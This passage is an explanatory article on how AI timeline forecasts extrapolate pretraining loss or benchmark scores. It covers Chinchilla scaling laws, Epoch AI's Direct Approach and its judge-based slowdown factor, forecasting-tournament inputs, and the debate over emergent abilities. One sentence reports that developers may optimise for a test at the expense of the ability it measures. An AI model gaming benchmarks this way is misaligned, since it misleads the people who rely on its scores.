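# Pretraining loss or measured capability: what AI timeline forecasts extrapolate

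## How AI timeline models use a bridge variable

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, usually one with large economic or scientific consequences. Survey organisers ask researchers for dates, prediction platforms pool the guesses of many forecasters, and a smaller group of analysts builds quantitative models that calculate a date from measured trends. The dates vary widely, partly because the milestones differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

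Many of the quantitative models forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, used the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often use a definition that is easier to check, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Both definitions describe AI's effects, which makes it hard to forecast transformative AI from trends in the technology.

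The obvious trend to start from is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. It depends on chip prices and budgets, which have long records, and for frontier models it has grown by a factor of roughly four to six a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Extending that trend a few years is reasonable, but it is much harder to say what a given amount of compute would make possible. Nobody has ever observed a transformative AI, so no past cases show how much compute it would take to cause an industrial revolution.

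Compute alone does not determine what a model can do, even at levels that developers reached years ago. Google's DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same number of operations as its predecessor Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and four times the text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 academic subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

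Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, also for Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast mostly from compute. It used estimates of the brain's computing capacity as an anchor and projected when developers would have comparable resources. Its median date was around 2050, and Cotra later moved her estimate earlier. Sarma and colleagues object that estimates of the brain's capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has demonstrated the assumed step from brain-sized compute to general intelligence.

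Other models use a more informative intermediate quantity, called the bridge variable. They project it forward and then convert the projection into a statement about impact.

**inputs or calendar time → bridge variable → impact**

The left arrow is the input link, the step from inputs or dates to a value of the bridge variable. The right arrow is the impact link, the step from that value to a claim about what AI can do in the world. Suppose a forecaster believes that the best model gains ten points a year on an accountancy exam, and that a model scoring 90 could run an accounts department. The first belief is the input link, and a few years of exam results would test it. The second is the impact link, which no number of exam results can test.

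Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations, so forecasters often work with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In an extreme example, the AI company Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to match an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times fewer FLOPs. If the claim holds, the two training runs had about the same effective compute.

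### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this, normally on held-out text that the developer has kept out of training. For each position the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The evaluator looks up the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over all *T* positions:

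$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.92 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, 0.92. The loss also equals the negative logarithm of the probabilities' geometric mean. Here that mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.40, and −ln 0.40 is about 0.92. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss a great deal, since the negative logarithm grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

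Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy, the term from information theory, or log-perplexity, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.92 means a perplexity of 2.5, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, reported that GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation text, which comes from its own codebase. With natural logarithms, that is a typical probability of 0.40 for the true token.

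Pretraining loss describes a model at the end of pretraining. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step before answering also lets a model do far more without lowering its loss.

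### Why loss falls slowly as compute grows

Loss owes its appeal as a bridge variable to the scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of training compute, parameters and data. Researchers train many small models cheaply, fit the formula to the results and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger run before they pay for it, a procedure that *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) sets out plainly. The best-known formula is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 training runs, and it takes its name from Chinchilla:

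$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants *A* and *B* scale these terms, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

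As a rule of thumb, training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. A scaling law published by Kaplan and others in 2020 favoured putting most of any extra compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion, which is why Chinchilla outperformed Gopher.

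The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours off a chart in the DeepMind paper. They refitted the formula and obtained *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, *α* = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and *β* = 0.366. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

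With the corrected constants, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute, split evenly, allows about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text. Both exponents are close to a third, and 3.2 raised to that power is about 1.5, so each shortfall drops to roughly two thirds of its former size. The floor, *E*, stays the same. Halving the part of the loss that a developer can reduce takes nearly fifty times the compute. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla's compute budget and to larger ones, assuming the developer always makes the best split.

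| Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.152 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.155 |

A thousandfold increase in compute raises the typical probability only from 0.139 to 0.155. Yet increases in compute like this have accompanied very large changes in what language models can do, which no one would expect from the loss figures alone.

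These values can't be compared with OpenAI's, because losses are comparable only when measured on the same text. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is far below Chinchilla's supposed floor of 1.8 but doesn't contradict it, since the floor depends on the kind of text and how it is split into tokens. Chinchilla was trained mostly on text from the web and books, whereas GPT-4's loss was measured on computer code, which is more predictable.

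The formula also has weak points. The runs used to fit it stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so even the first row of the table is an extrapolation. It treats the effects of size and data as independent, but the fits in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) suggest that they interact. It also assumes that the model sees every piece of text once, though developers often repeat their data. The most awkward uncertainty is the height of the floor. Chinchilla's loss was 0.23 above it under DeepMind's constants and 0.16 above it under Epoch AI's, although the total loss is almost the same. This difference matters a good deal to forecasters who draw conclusions from how close a model is to the ideal predictor, though it hardly matters to engineers choosing a model size.

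### Two families of forecast

One family of forecasts uses pretraining loss as the bridge variable. The forecaster projects spending, hardware and algorithms to get effective compute for each future year, and a scaling law converts that into a loss. The main example is Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains for newcomers. Hundreds of controlled experiments support the link from compute to loss, which is unusually strong evidence for work of this kind. The link from loss to ability is harder to establish. Pachocki, who argues for loss as a shared measure of progress, grants that it "does not directly correspond to a task we care about", and that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He also expects ever smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest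 achievable loss.

The other family extrapolates measured capability using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret than losses because people can take the same test. On MMLU, for example, random guessing gives 25%, and human experts average 89.8%. But scores have a maximum. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU in 2020, and by 2024 several models had passed 86%, which left very little room to measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues add that test questions leak into training data, and that developers may optimise for a test at the expense of the ability it is meant to measure. Forecasters in this family have looked for measures with more room to grow, notably the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete (METR's time horizon) and indices that combine many benchmarks into one score. Their input link is commonly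 a line fitted to results by release date. The line doesn't account for why models improved, so it can't predict a change in the trend if spending on compute slows.

Both families face the same two questions: how much data supports the input link, and how does the forecaster justify the impact link?

The reliability of the input link depends on the number of observations, the range they cover and how far past that range the forecast goes. A scaling law fitted to 400 runs can still predict poorly at a million times the scale of the largest one, while a short series of dated results may be good enough for a forecast of next year.

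The impact link needs different scrutiny because a forecaster may have measured it, argued for it or simply chosen a threshold. It may also end before any impact. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it begins to change productivity or labour markets. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so that lag may be a poor guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

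## Epoch AI's Direct Approach: from loss to a date

The best-known forecast that uses pretraining loss as its bridge variable grew out of a cruder one. In 2021 Matthew Barnett plotted the perplexities of successive language models and extended the trend to see when it would reach an estimate of human-level perplexity. He took human level to be the entropy of natural text, which corresponds to the minimum loss in the Chinchilla scaling law. A model would need infinite compute to reach that minimum, so in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett (2023) asked how close to it a model has to come.

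He worked out an answer with Tamay Besiroglu, a colleague at Epoch AI. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) imagine a judge who reads a text without knowing whether a human expert or a model wrote it. The better the model, the more the judge has to read before deciding. They reason that if the judge can read a whole scientific paper and still not know, the model must be about as competent as a scientist. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach because it works from measured losses and makes no comparison with the brain.

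### From excess loss to the length of text a judge needs

The method starts from an identity in information theory. Call the probability distribution of human text *p* and the model's distribution *q*. The model's loss on human text is then the sum of two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

*H(p)* is the entropy of human text. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Barnett and Besiroglu equate *H(p)* with the floor *E* in the scaling law, which makes the excess loss, *L* − *E*, the divergence per token between human text and the model's imitation of it.

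The divergence determines how quickly an ideal judge, who knows both distributions exactly, can tell them apart. The judge starts with even odds and updates them at every token. Suppose the next word is "however", which human writers would use at this point 2% of the time and the model 1% of the time. The odds that a human wrote the text double, so their logarithm rises by ln 2, or 0.69. The next word may lower the odds. But if a human did write the text, the average rise in the log odds per token is equal to the divergence.

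A judge who accepts a 10% chance of error stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction. That takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The expected length of text is therefore

$$k \approx \frac{\ln 9}{L - E}$$

With an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, the judge needs about 2,200 tokens on average, though single trials vary a lot because the odds fluctuate as the judge reads. Barnett and Besiroglu's fuller formula accounts for trials that end in a wrong verdict, which lowers the average to about 1,760. They call the average number of tokens needed, *k*, the model's k-performance, and halving the excess loss doubles it.

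Words in a text depend on the words before them, so the judge's pieces of evidence aren't independent. To keep the formula, Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning its statistics don't change over time and one long enough sample represents the whole. They concede that real language isn't like this. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, wonders whether texts that contain new scientific discoveries could fit the assumption. One reader of Barnett's post thought the assumption biases the forecast towards early dates, since much of what people write depends on events that the model never sees.

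### Correcting for a human judge

Under DeepMind's original constants, Chinchilla's excess loss was about 0.23, so an ideal judge would recognise its text after nine or ten tokens. No person could do that. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide each of the judge's updates by a constant, the slowdown factor *s*, which multiplies the text required by the same amount:

$$k \approx \frac{s \ln 9}{L - E}$$

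They also consider a judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence, and show that this comes to the same thing on average.

Nobody had measured *s*. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text one word at a time, stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it, and earn rewards for speed and accuracy. For the forecast, Epoch AI polled its own staff to estimate *s*. The distribution has a median of 53, with 15% of the probability below about 10 and 15% above 290. Epoch AI calls *s* perhaps the most subjective of its parameters.

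In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (2024), Yuxi Liu estimated the slowdown from existing data. In a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?", players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading, by Liu's estimate, 30 to 50 tokens from their partner. That is 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge should get about 0.14 from GPT-4 if Chinchilla's scaling law applies to it, which implies a slowdown between 5 and 14. The figure is rough, since the game used several different bots and GPT-4's training compute is an estimate, but it is much lower than the staff's median.

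Liu also doubts that the proposed experiment would work. To score the volunteers against an ideal judge, the experimenter must know the probability that a human would write a given passage, and nobody can calculate that for a phrase missing from the reference texts. Liu would rather have people tell two language models apart, because the probabilities are available for both.

Sempere objects to the constant itself, because judges who know that they update too slowly could update faster, and because people also mistake signs of a machine for signs of a human. He also worries about models whose text is almost always convincing but occasionally contains a glaring mistake, like a malformed hand in a generated picture. One such mistake can make a doubtful judge nearly certain, whereas the formula assumes that the judge's confidence ends close to the threshold. Still, he considers most of these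 assumptions reasonable approximations.

### Choosing a length and solving for compute

The forecaster must next decide how long a text the model has to sustain. Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific research as the task, reasoning that automating it cheaply would speed up economic growth, and they simplified research to writing good papers. The average paper in 2014 was 8.4 pages long, which Epoch AI converts to about 5,600 tokens. Its staff's estimates of the required length have an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers.

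The scaling law then supplies the compute. If the developer always makes the best split between model size and text, DeepMind's constants reduce to a single power law, which Liu gives as an excess loss of 1070 / *C*^0.154, where *C* is the number of training operations. Combining this with the judge's formula and solving for *C* gives

$$C \approx \left(\frac{1070\,k}{s \ln 9}\right)^{1/0.154}$$

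With the middle values, *k* = 21,000 and *s* = 53, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.0055 nats a token. Reaching that level takes roughly 2 × 10^34 operations, compared with about 10^25 for the largest training runs of 2023.

The exponent, 1/0.154, is about 6.5, so requiring text ten times as long, or assuming a judge ten times as sharp, multiplies the compute by about three million. The table gives the formula's results for the two lengths and for low, middle and high values of the slowdown.

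| Slowdown factor | Compute for 5,600 tokens (one paper) | Compute for 21,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10^35 | 1 × 10^39 |
| 53 | 4 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^34 |
| 290 | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^29 |

None of these inputs is outlandish, yet the resulting estimates differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. Oddly, a less perceptive judge brings transformative AI closer. The estimate in the bottom left cell is only a few times larger than training runs developers had already carried out.

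Barnett calibrated his own estimate on Chinchilla. He suggests that someone who thinks Chinchilla could reason coherently over a tweet but not over a short blog post should put the slowdown between 10 and 50 and extend the corresponding lines to the length of a scientific paper. That led him to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 operations with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper bound of about 10^40. This calibration is based on how long a text the model can reason coherently over, whereas the formula concerns how long a judge takes to recognise a model's text. The two can differ, because a model can reason badly in fluent prose or reason well in a recognisable style.

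Putting probability distributions on both parameters gives a distribution of compute requirements, part of which falls below levels developers had already reached. One reader noticed that an early version gave about a 12% chance that transformative AI already existed. Epoch AI later shifted the distribution upwards to account for the fact that it did not.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model whose work nobody can tell from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert, because any weakness would give it away. But a model can be that competent and still be distinguishable. A Go program can beat every human player with moves no human would make, and an AI might do excellent research in a style that is easy to recognise. Training a model to copy scientists is therefore sufficient to automate their work but not necessary, so the compute it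 needs is an upper bound on the compute required. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning are ways to automate the work with less compute, because they add ability without lowering pretraining loss.

Epoch AI calls its upper bound on compute soft because it holds only for a given set of parameter values. Sempere describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional above all on the scaling law continuing to hold, and thinks the paper should have made this clearer. Barnett was aware that the bound might be so far above the true requirement that the approach would be "fairly useless".

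Forecasting a date requires a central estimate, however, so Epoch AI compressed the distribution of requirements towards 10^25 operations by a factor of 5/7 on a log scale. A requirement of 10^32, for example, becomes 10^30. Epoch AI justified this by judging that the ceiling is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if language models remain the dominant approach, but it did not derive the 5/7 from any measurement.

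### From compute to a date

The interactive model that Epoch AI released in 2023 compares this requirement with the compute that developers are likely to have. It multiplies three projections:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic gain}$$

Projected spending on the largest training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows until it approaches a cap of between about 0.01% and 1.5% of world output. Each dollar buys 4 × 10^17 operations in 2023, and more in later years as chips improve and become more specialised for AI. Epoch AI extrapolates algorithmic progress from computer vision, where efficiency had improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and adjusts the rate because language models may progress at a different one. It then draws a value for every uncertain input, runs the projection, and records the first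 year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. It repeats this many times, and the forecast is the distribution of those years.

The date can be roughly estimated by hand. In 2023, $61 million bought about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The 5/7 adjustment lowers the middle requirement from 2 × 10^34 operations to about 4 × 10^31, which is still a little over six orders of magnitude more than $61 million bought. At the central rates in the model's appendix, and assuming chips improve by 30% a year, spending, algorithms and hardware together add about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace the gap closes around 2031, or around 2034 without the adjustment.

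The model's 2023 default settings gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Later versions gave earlier dates. In 2024, Convergence Analysis found a median of 2033, and Epoch AI's current table gives 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its assumed spending growth from between 34% and 91% a year to between 146% and 246%. The new range begins near the top of the 26% to 151% range that Epoch AI cites for 2015 to 2022. The appendix still uses about 63%, so it is unclear which rate produced the published dates.

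Epoch AI warns that the outputs aren't its authors' "all-things-considered views" and describes them as illustrations of what well-informed extrapolation predicts. Barnett went further in his post and wrote that the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thought existing models were probably worse. Besiroglu's own timelines are much later than the model's. The description of the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* gives him and his colleague Ege Erdil timelines of 2045 or beyond.

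Liu shows how much the forecast depends on the projections. Liu holds algorithms and prices at their 2023 levels, uses a slowdown of 10, and calculates that GPT-4 would last about 170 tokens in a Turing test. A model that could last for a 4,000-word paper would need two billion times as much compute, which would cost about 200 years of world output. Liu uses much the same formula as Epoch AI but concludes that the first human-level AI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

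The Direct Approach takes its three projections from Cotra's Biological Anchors but replaces her estimate of the compute requirement. She combined six anchors, ranging from the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood to the computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history, into a distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. She had considered extrapolating the abilities of AI systems directly, but set the idea aside because nobody could say what the vertical axis of such a chart should measure. Barnett's answer was loss. He criticised her distribution as too broad to be informative, although his own isn't clearly narrower. The 2023 paper's ranges for slowdown and task length imply a middle 80% that covers about 18 orders of magnitude. His better argument is that researchers can measure the slowdown and test the Direct Approach on small tasks, such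 as chess, while the brain anchors make no predictions short of human-level AI. Cotra's dates also suffered from an input that both methods share, the rate of algorithmic progress. A contributor to *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, blames a "woefully low" figure for making her forecast far too late.

### The same model with other forecasters' inputs

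The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, helps show where the disagreement about dates lies. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts made predictions on many questions, including how fast spending on AI training and the efficiency of algorithms would grow. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, entered their predictions into Epoch AI's model and left its compute requirement unchanged. The institute had also asked the forecasters directly, in a survey after the tournament, how likely transformative AI was by 2070.

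| | Epoch AI's 2023 defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending, per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude per year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Model's median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' direct answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth accounts for more of the difference in the model's output than any other input, with algorithmic progress close behind. Some of this gap reflects timing, because Epoch AI could use research that appeared after the tournament closed in October 2022.

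The larger gap, though, is in the last two rows. Replacing the model's inputs with the forecasters' own views on money and algorithms lowers the probability by 23 points for the superforecasters and 11 for the experts, but their direct answers are another 49 points lower in both groups. Most of the disagreement must therefore concern what Hadshar held fixed, namely how much compute is enough and what happens once somebody has it.

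Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, whereas the simulation counts it as achieved as soon as a developer could afford the compute. A forecaster could accept every step of the calculation and still doubt that such growth would follow by 2070. The tournament had no question on the compute requirement, so the comparison can't separate that doubt from scepticism about the requirement.

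### Extrapolation, scientific text and the floor

The largest training run behind the Chinchilla formula used about 5 × 10^22 operations. The middle case above calls for 2 × 10^34, which is more than eleven orders of magnitude larger. Sempere notes that the formula has four adjustable constants, plus a floor that researchers can only estimate along with them. He expects most of the forecast's uncertainty to come from whether the formula continues to hold. Barnett and Besiroglu reply that such power laws have held over many orders of magnitude, and for data other than text. Barnett adds that Biological Anchors needs the same assumption. That is a fair point when comparing the two methods, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to hold.

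Even small corrections within the measured range change the forecast. Convergence Analysis ran a version of Epoch AI's code that differs somewhat from the interactive model, first with DeepMind's constants and then with Epoch AI's corrected ones. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 operations, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. If scaling alone had to deliver 2 × 10^34 operations, with the increase split evenly between model size and training text, the developer would also need about 180,000 times as much text as Chinchilla had.

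The formula also describes loss on web text, while the forecast concerns scientific papers. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that developers have probably already used most scientific papers, so more data might lower the overall loss without improving a model's science. Barnett agreed that a law fitted to scientific text would be better but said he had none. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), from the Kempner Institute, found that a scaling law applies only to the distribution it was fitted to, but that simple power laws connect a model's losses on different datasets. Converting from web text to papers therefore looks feasible, though someone would still have to fit the conversion at the scales the forecast needs.

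Another of Barnett's readers objected that *E* is only the lowest loss that one architecture could approach on one dataset, with no necessary connection to the entropy of language. Barnett replied that the two should be equal for a flexible enough family of models, but granted that real models probably fall short, for example because they see only a limited stretch of text at a time. Liu converts DeepMind's floor to 0.54 bits per character. Independent estimates from text compression and from people guessing the next letter are mostly around 0.8, but many of those are only upper limits, so they don't settle the question. The floor is also hard to estimate precisely enough. Epoch AI's refit gives it a standard error of 0.03 nats, while the middle case needs an excess loss of 0.0055. The method calculates the excess from the formula's other terms, but those terms are fitted together with the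 floor, so an error in one carries over to the others.

### Whether passing for a scientist means doing science

A scientific paper comes at the end of a long process of choosing questions, running experiments and collecting data. Barnett argues that papers can be used to judge whether a model can do the whole process, because it can't reliably produce high-quality, fraud-free papers unless it can carry out those steps. Several readers doubted this. One pointed out that most science requires observing the world, and that scientists spend heavily on equipment because reading can't tell them whether an idea is true. Another observed that a short equation may rest on far more thought than its length suggests, so the length of a paper would be too low a threshold. A third argued that important papers go beyond everything already written, so a model that imitates existing papers perfectly may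 only restate what people know.

Barnett replied to the last point that models such as GPT-3.5 already wrote original poems, which suggests that imitation teaches them to do what writers do. He largely accepted the point about experiments. He explained that he wanted to predict when models could reason reliably at a human level over long stretches of text. He had assumed that transformative AI would follow, but he hadn't defended that assumption and found it questionable himself.

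The slowdown factor weakens the argument further. A judge who can detect any flaw would expose an incompetent model, so passing that judge's test is good evidence of competence. But in the middle case above, the judge is 53 times slower than the ideal. An ideal judge would need only about 400 tokens to identify a model that passes for human over 21,000 tokens with this one. The model's papers could contain errors that human readers overlook and that would still ruin an experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu do allow the judge tools and unlimited time, which would catch more of these errors. But a sharper judge has a lower slowdown factor, which raises the compute requirement by orders of magnitude. The forecaster therefore has to choose between a demanding test that puts transformative AI far off and an easier one that is weaker evidence of ability.

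Barnett himself listed the method's "somewhat dubious interpretation" of loss among its weaknesses. He doubted that the loss on a task shows much about what a model can do, and thought forecasters might need benchmark results instead.

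## Predicting benchmark scores from loss and compute

Three years before Barnett's post, soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, Lukas Finnveden had combined loss with benchmark results. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) he forecast the loss of larger models with a scaling law and converted that loss into test scores with a second fitted curve:

**compute → pretraining loss → benchmark score → impact**

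His data came from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which gives the scores of eight models of different sizes on dozens of tests. OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, which is inefficiently many for the small models and makes them unusually good for their size. A line through scores plotted against size would therefore understate what a developer gains by scaling up efficiently. Plotting scores against loss avoids this problem.

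Tests also differ in how much a model can score by guessing, so Finnveden rescaled them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

On an exam with four options, chance is 25%, so an accuracy of 70% is rescaled to 0.6 if the maximum is 100%. Finnveden set the maximum partly by guesswork. Where OpenAI reported human performance, he put the maximum about five points above that, and for translation he chose a figure "somewhat arbitrarily". He then sorted the tests into eleven categories and averaged over categories, because arithmetic had ten tests and would otherwise have counted too heavily.

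Scores in most categories rose in roughly straight lines and at similar rates when plotted against the logarithm of the loss. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters didn't improve at first, then improved very fast. Scores on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, barely changed until the largest model.

Finnveden extended the trends both as straight lines and as sigmoids, S-shaped curves that flatten near the maximum. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the sigmoids to be somewhat pessimistic. It is hard to predict where an S-curve will bend from noisy early points, so he had no good way to choose between the two.

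He converted loss to compute using the scaling law that Kaplan and others published in 2020. Near-perfect scores appeared to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and three would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that five or six would be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He lowered that estimate to $10–100 billion to account for better algorithms, partly offset by possible data shortages, and thought cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years might lower it to $1–10 billion.

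Finnveden judged that a model at that level could automate customer service, routine assistant work and literature searches, though probably not most economic activity. No measurement supports this judgment, and he warned that it is very hard to tell how impressive a benchmark is, because models often solve one through statistical regularities that its designers missed. Finnveden (2023) lists two follow-up posts, which add Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 to the comparison.

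### Whether equal loss means equal scores

The method works only if a small model trained on a lot of text scores the same as a large model trained on less when their losses are equal. Finnveden called this his crucial assumption. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by training more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and mixture of English and Chinese training text. They gave the models twelve tests.

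Models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a scene. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower loss always came with a higher score. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in figures they read off charts for Meta's LLaMA models, except during the early training of the largest one.

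On four of the twelve tests, however, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These tests were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school maths problems in both English and Chinese. A forecaster who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no trend to extend. The figure of 2.2 applies only to that mixture of text.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

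Researchers already disagreed about flat stretches like these. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness usually comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, each digit is one token, and the test gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *p*⁵. The table compares that score with a count of wrong digits.

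| Probability of each correct digit | Loss per digit | All five digits correct | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

While the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the exact-match score stays low and may be zero on a small test. It then rises sharply. The number of wrong digits falls steadily throughout.

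Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sudden jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches. When they kept exact matches but generated many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

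Du and colleagues replied by rescoring MMLU and the Chinese exam with continuous measures, including the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. The improvement still began at the loss threshold. One of the measures, the Brier score, sums the squared errors in the model's probabilities. It also improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model is getting better at the task.

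Later work mostly supports a mixed answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scores addition by the worst loss on any token of the answer, a measure with no scoring cut-off that could create a jump. The distribution of results across training runs still had two separate peaks. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tests small models on a different task and reports that most model sizes acquired each ability at about the same loss, as Du and colleagues would expect. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence, but researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures.

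Even where an all-or-nothing metric causes a sudden jump in scores, knowing this helps a forecaster only a little. Someone who wants a sum done needs every digit to be right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one. Predicting that score from smooth progress requires the loss on the digits of the answer, but a scaling law forecasts the average loss over all kinds of text.

### Single tests and averages

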